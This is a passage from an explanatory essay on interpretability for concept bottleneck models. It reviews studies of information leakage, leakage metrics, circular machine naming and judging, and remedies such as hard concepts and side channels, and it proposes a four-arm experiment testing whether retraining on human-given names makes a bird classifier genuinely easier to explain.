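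*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* found signs in the knee X-ray task that a unit named for one concept can also carry other information. Its researchers trained bottlenecks with only one of the ten clinical concepts and compared each with a model that received the concept's true value. The models given true values had typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80 in the arthritis grade, depending on the concept. The jointly trained bottlenecks had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. A single concept can't contain that much information about the grade, so the unit must have carried other information too. Training the concept half first removed most of the advantage.

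Training the concept half first doesn't always prevent leakage, though. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) tested this on handwritten digits with every 4 and 5 removed. They trained one network to score each digit for "is a 4" and "is a 5", then trained a second to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. The correct answer to both questions was always no, so the concepts should have been useless and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

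The training did not require a code. A score for "is a 4" depends on how far a digit lies from the network's boundary between 4s and everything else, so it also reflects roughly where the digit lies among the others. The second network could use that position to separate odd digits from even ones. Mahinpei and colleagues warn against treating such a score's usefulness as evidence about the concept itself. For example, a predicted score for "increased tremors" could help to diagnose Parkinson's disease even if tremors and the disease don't go together in the data.

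Missing names make leakage worse, which matters for a naming project that leaves 20% to 40% of activations unnamed. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the correct answer was yes if at least two of three independent numbers were positive. The network had named units for only two of the numbers. A model given the true signs of those two numbers reached an AUC of 0.875, while the jointly trained network reached 0.999. Each of its two named units also predicted whether the third number was positive, with an AUC of about 0.75.

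Leakage inflates coverage when coverage means the share of the output that named concepts account for. Suppose the unit named "wing" contributes 6 points to a score of 10, but would contribute only 2 if it recorded only whether a wing was present. Its measured share is 60%, although the name accounts for only 20%.

### Can researchers measure leakage?

Several groups have proposed leakage scores. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses one that compares what a concept's predicted value and its true value reveal about the answer:

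leakage = (information in the predicted value − information in the true value) ÷ total uncertainty about the answer

Negative results count as 0, and the reported figure is the average over concepts. In the wing example, every picture shows a wing, so the true value reveals nothing about the species. The predicted value reveals it exactly, so the leakage is 1. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead measures how much a concept's decimals reveal about the answer once the yes-or-no value is known.

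A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed the first kind of score for four types of concept model. A plain bottleneck scored 0.05, two more elaborate types scored 0.10 and 0.11, and the fourth scored 0.002. The fourth had so little leakage because it predicted the answer from the image without using its concepts. Its named units were pure, but explanations built from them would have been wrong.

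An average over single concepts can also miss information encoded in two concepts together. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a network that scores "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and does the opposite for dogs. Comparing the two scores reveals the animal, even though each alone might reveal little. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a score for the whole set of concepts. The calculation starts with the concepts least related to the answer, adds the others in order, and checks at each step whether the learned values predict the answer better than the true ones.

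To calculate these scores, researchers need true concept values to compare against and must estimate the amounts of information from data. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that their measure followed the expected trends on artificial data, but its stability depended on the classifier used for the estimate. They left real datasets mostly to future work. For now, leakage scores are better for comparing similar models than for certifying that a name is complete.

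### Warning signs that disappear

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues built their interface partly to find decisions that were right for the wrong reason, which could point to future failures. An activation map that highlighted the edge of a picture was useful for this because nobody could give it a sensible name. Retraining to raise coverage discourages such maps, whether or not the network still uses the edge.

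The 90% rule for significant activations makes it easy for coverage to rise while an unnamed feature still decides the answer. Suppose a decision has contributions of 6 from "eye", 2.8 from "wing" and 1.2 from an unnamed X-feature that marks the edge. The two named features supply 88% of the positive evidence, so the edge counts as significant and the decision has only partial coverage. If retraining changes the contributions to 6, 3.1 and 0.9, the named features supply 91%, so the edge drops out of the explanation and the decision has complete coverage. But if the winning species leads by only 0.5 points, the edge's contribution of 0.9 still decides the answer.

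Names can also stop people from looking at maps. Someone who reads "leg colour: yellow" in a concept bottleneck may assume that the network used the legs. In the maps from *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* for the bird task, "leg colour" didn't highlight the legs and "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird. Every bird of a species had the same labels, so the networks may have recognised the species and worked out its leg colour from that. The researchers acknowledge that the mapping methods may not suit this kind of network.

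Even a map that looks sensible can mislead. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that different concepts often had similar maps on the same picture. For one sparrow, the maps for brown upper parts, a striped breast and a short bill looked alike. Someone who saw only the breast map might conclude that the network had examined the breast, even though it also used the same pixels to judge the bill.

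Before retraining, a naming project could save the unnamed activation maps and their pictures so that any warning signs in them aren't lost. After retraining, researchers could cover the suspicious regions of those pictures and see whether the network's answers change. The new maps alone can't show whether the network still relies on those regions, since retraining may have moved the maps.

### Machines that name and machines that judge

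Large projects use language models to write the names and often to judge them. For Steerling-8B, a language model named the concepts and a language model rated how well the promoted tokens matched the names. If both models make the same mistake, a wrong name will get a high rating.

A judge that shares the namer's mistakes can miss many more wrong names. Suppose 20 of 100 names are wrong. A judge that catches 80% of wrong names, whatever the namer's mistakes, would miss four. A judge that shares the misunderstanding behind ten of the wrong names, but catches 80% of the other ten, would miss the first ten and two of the others, or 12 in total.

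The same problem affects concept labels for images. In Park's tests on everyday photographs, CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, supplied both the training labels and the "true" values for testing. The concept accuracy of 86% therefore means 86% agreement with CLIP. Park notes that CLIP's labels may not reflect what an individual image shows. The bird labels are a better test because they came from people.

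Machine judgements are more convincing when they can be tested against the network's activations, as in OpenAI's test of GPT-4's explanations for units in GPT-2. But the result depends on which texts are used in the test. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a sparse feature for words that start with S may fail to respond to "short" or "small", because more specific features respond to those words instead. A judge that sees only the words with the strongest responses would miss these exceptions and find the name perfect. To catch them, it would also have to see words that fit the name but don't activate the feature.

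### How good are the remedies?

One defence against circularity is to fix the meanings before training, as Guide Labs did for Steerling-8B, so that nobody can later adjust a name to suit whatever a unit has learned. Different training runs also share the same list of concepts, so their explanations can be compared. Fixing the meanings doesn't prevent leakage, however, as the "sports" example shows. Steerling-8B's independence loss and separate residual reduce some of the overlap but don't guarantee that the names are complete.

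Another defence is to pass on only hard concept values, which are yes or no instead of a score with decimals. A hard value that always matches the true label contains the same information as the label, so it can carry extra information only by being wrong. Eight yes-or-no units have 256 possible patterns, enough to encode 200 species, but to use them as a code the network would have to give wrong values, such as yes for a wing that isn't there, and people could see those errors.

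The evidence for hard values is fairly strong. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used two artificial datasets where the concepts revealed nothing about the answer. Scores with decimals still gave high accuracy, while hard values brought it down to about 50%, as they should. Havasi and colleagues compared the two approaches on the 200 bird species. "All concepts right" in the table is the share of pictures for which the model got all 112 concepts right.

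| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, concept loss weighted 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Joint training, concept loss weighted 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Hard values, concepts predicted separately | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard values, each concept predicted using the earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The top row is the clearest case of answers that don't follow from the named concepts. The model almost never described the bird fully correctly, but it usually got the species right. When Havasi and colleagues supplied the true concepts by hand, jointly trained models still made mistakes because the corrections erased the information hidden in the scores. The hard models improved with corrections. The bottom row also shows that preventing leakage needn't reduce accuracy much if the model can learn which concepts occur together.

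Hard, yes-or-no concept values can still leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, chosen at random, captured more about the digits than one might expect. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) likewise describes how information can reach the answer through irrelevant hard concepts. Even if every value is correct and none of the named concepts is related to the task, a long enough list of values can identify a picture.

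A third option is to add a side channel, so that the named units don't have to carry unnamed information. Havasi and colleagues added 100 unnamed yes-or-no units to the bird model and trained it with only some of the concepts. It matched the accuracy of the leaky model. Correcting the named concepts worked about as well as in a model trained on all of them, except when the side-channel model had only one or two groups of concepts. Their method can also predict without the side channel's information from the picture, though somewhat less accurately.

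The side channel provides a measure of what the names leave out:

completeness = information about the answer in the named concepts ÷ information in the named concepts and the picture together

If the named concepts supply 3 bits of information about the species and adding the picture brings the total to 4, completeness is 0.75. This measure is less misleading than a coverage score that attributes leaked information to the named concepts. It works best when concepts take hard values rather than decimals. When Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare unit to their model of three numbers but kept the decimals, the unit didn't consistently pick up the missing concept, and the named units still leaked.

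*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against treating all leakage as a fault. Real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model that must tell reptiles from other animals without the concept "scales" will do badly unless it gets that information some other way. The paper argues that such leakage can be benign if the model is accurate and still responds properly when someone corrects its concepts, and that training can encourage this by penalising wrong answers when all the concepts have their true values. Even without leakage, a model's concepts can't fully explain its predictions if important ones are missing.

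This is a good argument for tolerating leakage in a useful model, but it doesn't support a claim about coverage, because even benign leakage is information that the names leave out. To show that more of a network's decisions have become explainable, researchers have to subtract the leakage or send it through a side channel where people can measure it.

The remaining defence is to restrict the information the network can use. In the clothing experiments, training on pictures with the background removed changed behaviour more than constraining the maps did, and this method doesn't depend on how an explanation looks. The equivalent for names would be to make the network answer from its named activations alone for part of its training. It would then have to use them, although they could still carry information that their names don't describe.

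### Tests that training on names doesn't guarantee passing

A simple check on coverage is to recruit new annotators who supplied none of the training names and don't know which maps come from the retrained network. Researchers could show them maps from the original and retrained networks in random order and let them type whatever names they like. Adding maps from an untrained network would show how readily people name noise. If they name 30% of those, a coverage of 70% is less impressive than it looks. This test measures only plausibility, because a blind annotator can still name a map that misrepresents the network.

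Researchers can test whether the content of the names matters by retraining the network on shuffled names. Swapping the words "eye" and "wing" everywhere would leave the groups intact, so the network could learn them just as well. Researchers have to shuffle the names between individual activations instead, so that one activation named "eye" becomes "wing" and another stays "eye". Shuffling within each species would preserve how often each name occurs in that species.

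In a similar test, Park shuffled the concept labels. Models that used hard concept values fell to about chance accuracy, but a label-free model, which uses continuous scores, stayed almost as accurate as before. Its accuracy therefore depended little on whether its concepts meant anything. In the HINT experiments, random regions likewise produced the same gain as human ones.

A study should also use explanation methods that played no part in training. For example, if the retraining used maps based on gradients, researchers can cover parts of the image and record how the network's answer changes. A gain that appears only in the kind of map used in training is weak evidence that the network changed. Finding the gain with other methods too strengthens the evidence, though methods that work in similar ways can share the same errors.

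The strongest everyday test of an explanation is to predict the effect of a change before making it. Guide Labs calls for this agreement in interpretable models. If an explanation attributes 3 points of the score to the "wing" unit, switching off that unit should lower the score by about 3. In a model whose last step is a weighted sum, such as Steerling-8B, this is true by construction, so the test can't show that the unit is named correctly. A harder test is to paint over the wing in the photograph. If switching off the unit lowers the score by 3 but painting over the wing changes nothing, the unit responds to something other than wings.

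Correcting a concept is another change whose effect people can predict, since anyone who takes the concept names at face value would think true information should help. In Park's test on everyday photographs, 50 corrections helped the model with hard values but lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%, though some of that fall may come from the difficulty of choosing a "correct" value for a continuous score. Training on corrections, as Espinosa Zarlenga proposes, would make this test less informative, and researchers would then need to test a kind of change that the training hadn't included.

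A planted fault gives researchers a known answer to check against. They could add a pale square to the corner of most training pictures of one species without telling the annotators, then see whether anyone notices that the network uses it. They should also measure how much the network relies on the square, because it should disappear from the explanations if retraining removes that reliance, but people should still be able to find it otherwise.

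### A four-arm test of the 2018 proposal

These tests could be combined in one experiment on the bird classifier. Researchers would first train a classifier with a pale square in 80% of its mallard pictures, fit the X-feature modules, and collect names from one group of annotators, as in 2018. They would then compare four versions of the classifier:

- no retraining
- retraining on the species labels only, without names
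- retraining with the names shuffled between activations
- retraining with the real names

The three retrained versions would train on the same pictures for the same number of steps. In the two versions with names, the naming loss would change both the classifier and its attached module. The researchers would then discard the modules and fit new ones to all four classifiers, using only the three original loss terms. The names would no longer directly influence the X-features, so the names could fail to fit them. If people could still name more of the activations, the improvement would have to come from the classifier.

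New annotators would name the significant activations in photographs that no version had trained on, without knowing which version produced each activation. A separate group would read the explanations and predict which of two edits, such as painting over the eye or the wing, would lower the species score more. Random guesses would be right half the time. The table shows some possible results. Coverage is the share of significant activations that the new annotators can name.

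| No retraining | Without names | Shuffled names | Real names | Do people predict edits better with real names? | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | No | Retraining on names doesn't help |
| 70% | 80% | 80% | 80% | Either | Further training raises coverage, and names are unnecessary |
| 70% | 70% | 80% | 80% | Either | An extra loss raises coverage, whatever the names say |
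| 70% | 70% | 70% | 80% | No | The explanations look more complete but are no more informative |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 80% | Yes | The network has become easier to explain |

The last two rows have identical coverage, so coverage alone can't separate a circular result from a real one. It would also help to report how much of the positive evidence the names account for and how many significant activations each decision has.

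Real results would probably be less tidy. If coverage were 70% before retraining, 73% after retraining without names, 74% with shuffled names and 82% with real names, further training would account for 3 points of the gain, the extra loss for 1, and the content of the names for 8. Shuffled names could also do damage, as random regions did for VisFIS. If they lowered coverage to 65%, the gain from real names would be 17 points over shuffled names but 9 over retraining without names. The smaller figure would be the fairer estimate of what the names added.

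The pale square can be used to test whether retraining raised coverage but removed a warning that the classifier relies on the square. Suppose the original classifier recognises 90% of mallards with the square and 60% without it, and eight of twelve annotators notice that some maps mark the corner. After retraining with real names, only one of twelve notices. If the classifier now recognises 88% of mallards without the square, retraining has mostly removed its reliance on the square. If it still recognises only 60%, retraining has hidden that reliance, and the higher coverage would make the classifier more dangerous to trust.

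With 12 species, 50 new photographs of each and about two significant activations per photograph, each version would have around 1,200 activations to name. Assuming these are independent, the difference between two coverage figures near 70% would have a standard error of about 2 points, so a gain of 8 points would be easy to detect. But activations from the same photograph or network resemble each other, so the researchers would need to repeat each kind of retraining several times. A group that could test only three versions should leave out the one with no retraining, since comparing it with the others mixes the effect of the names with the effect of extra training.
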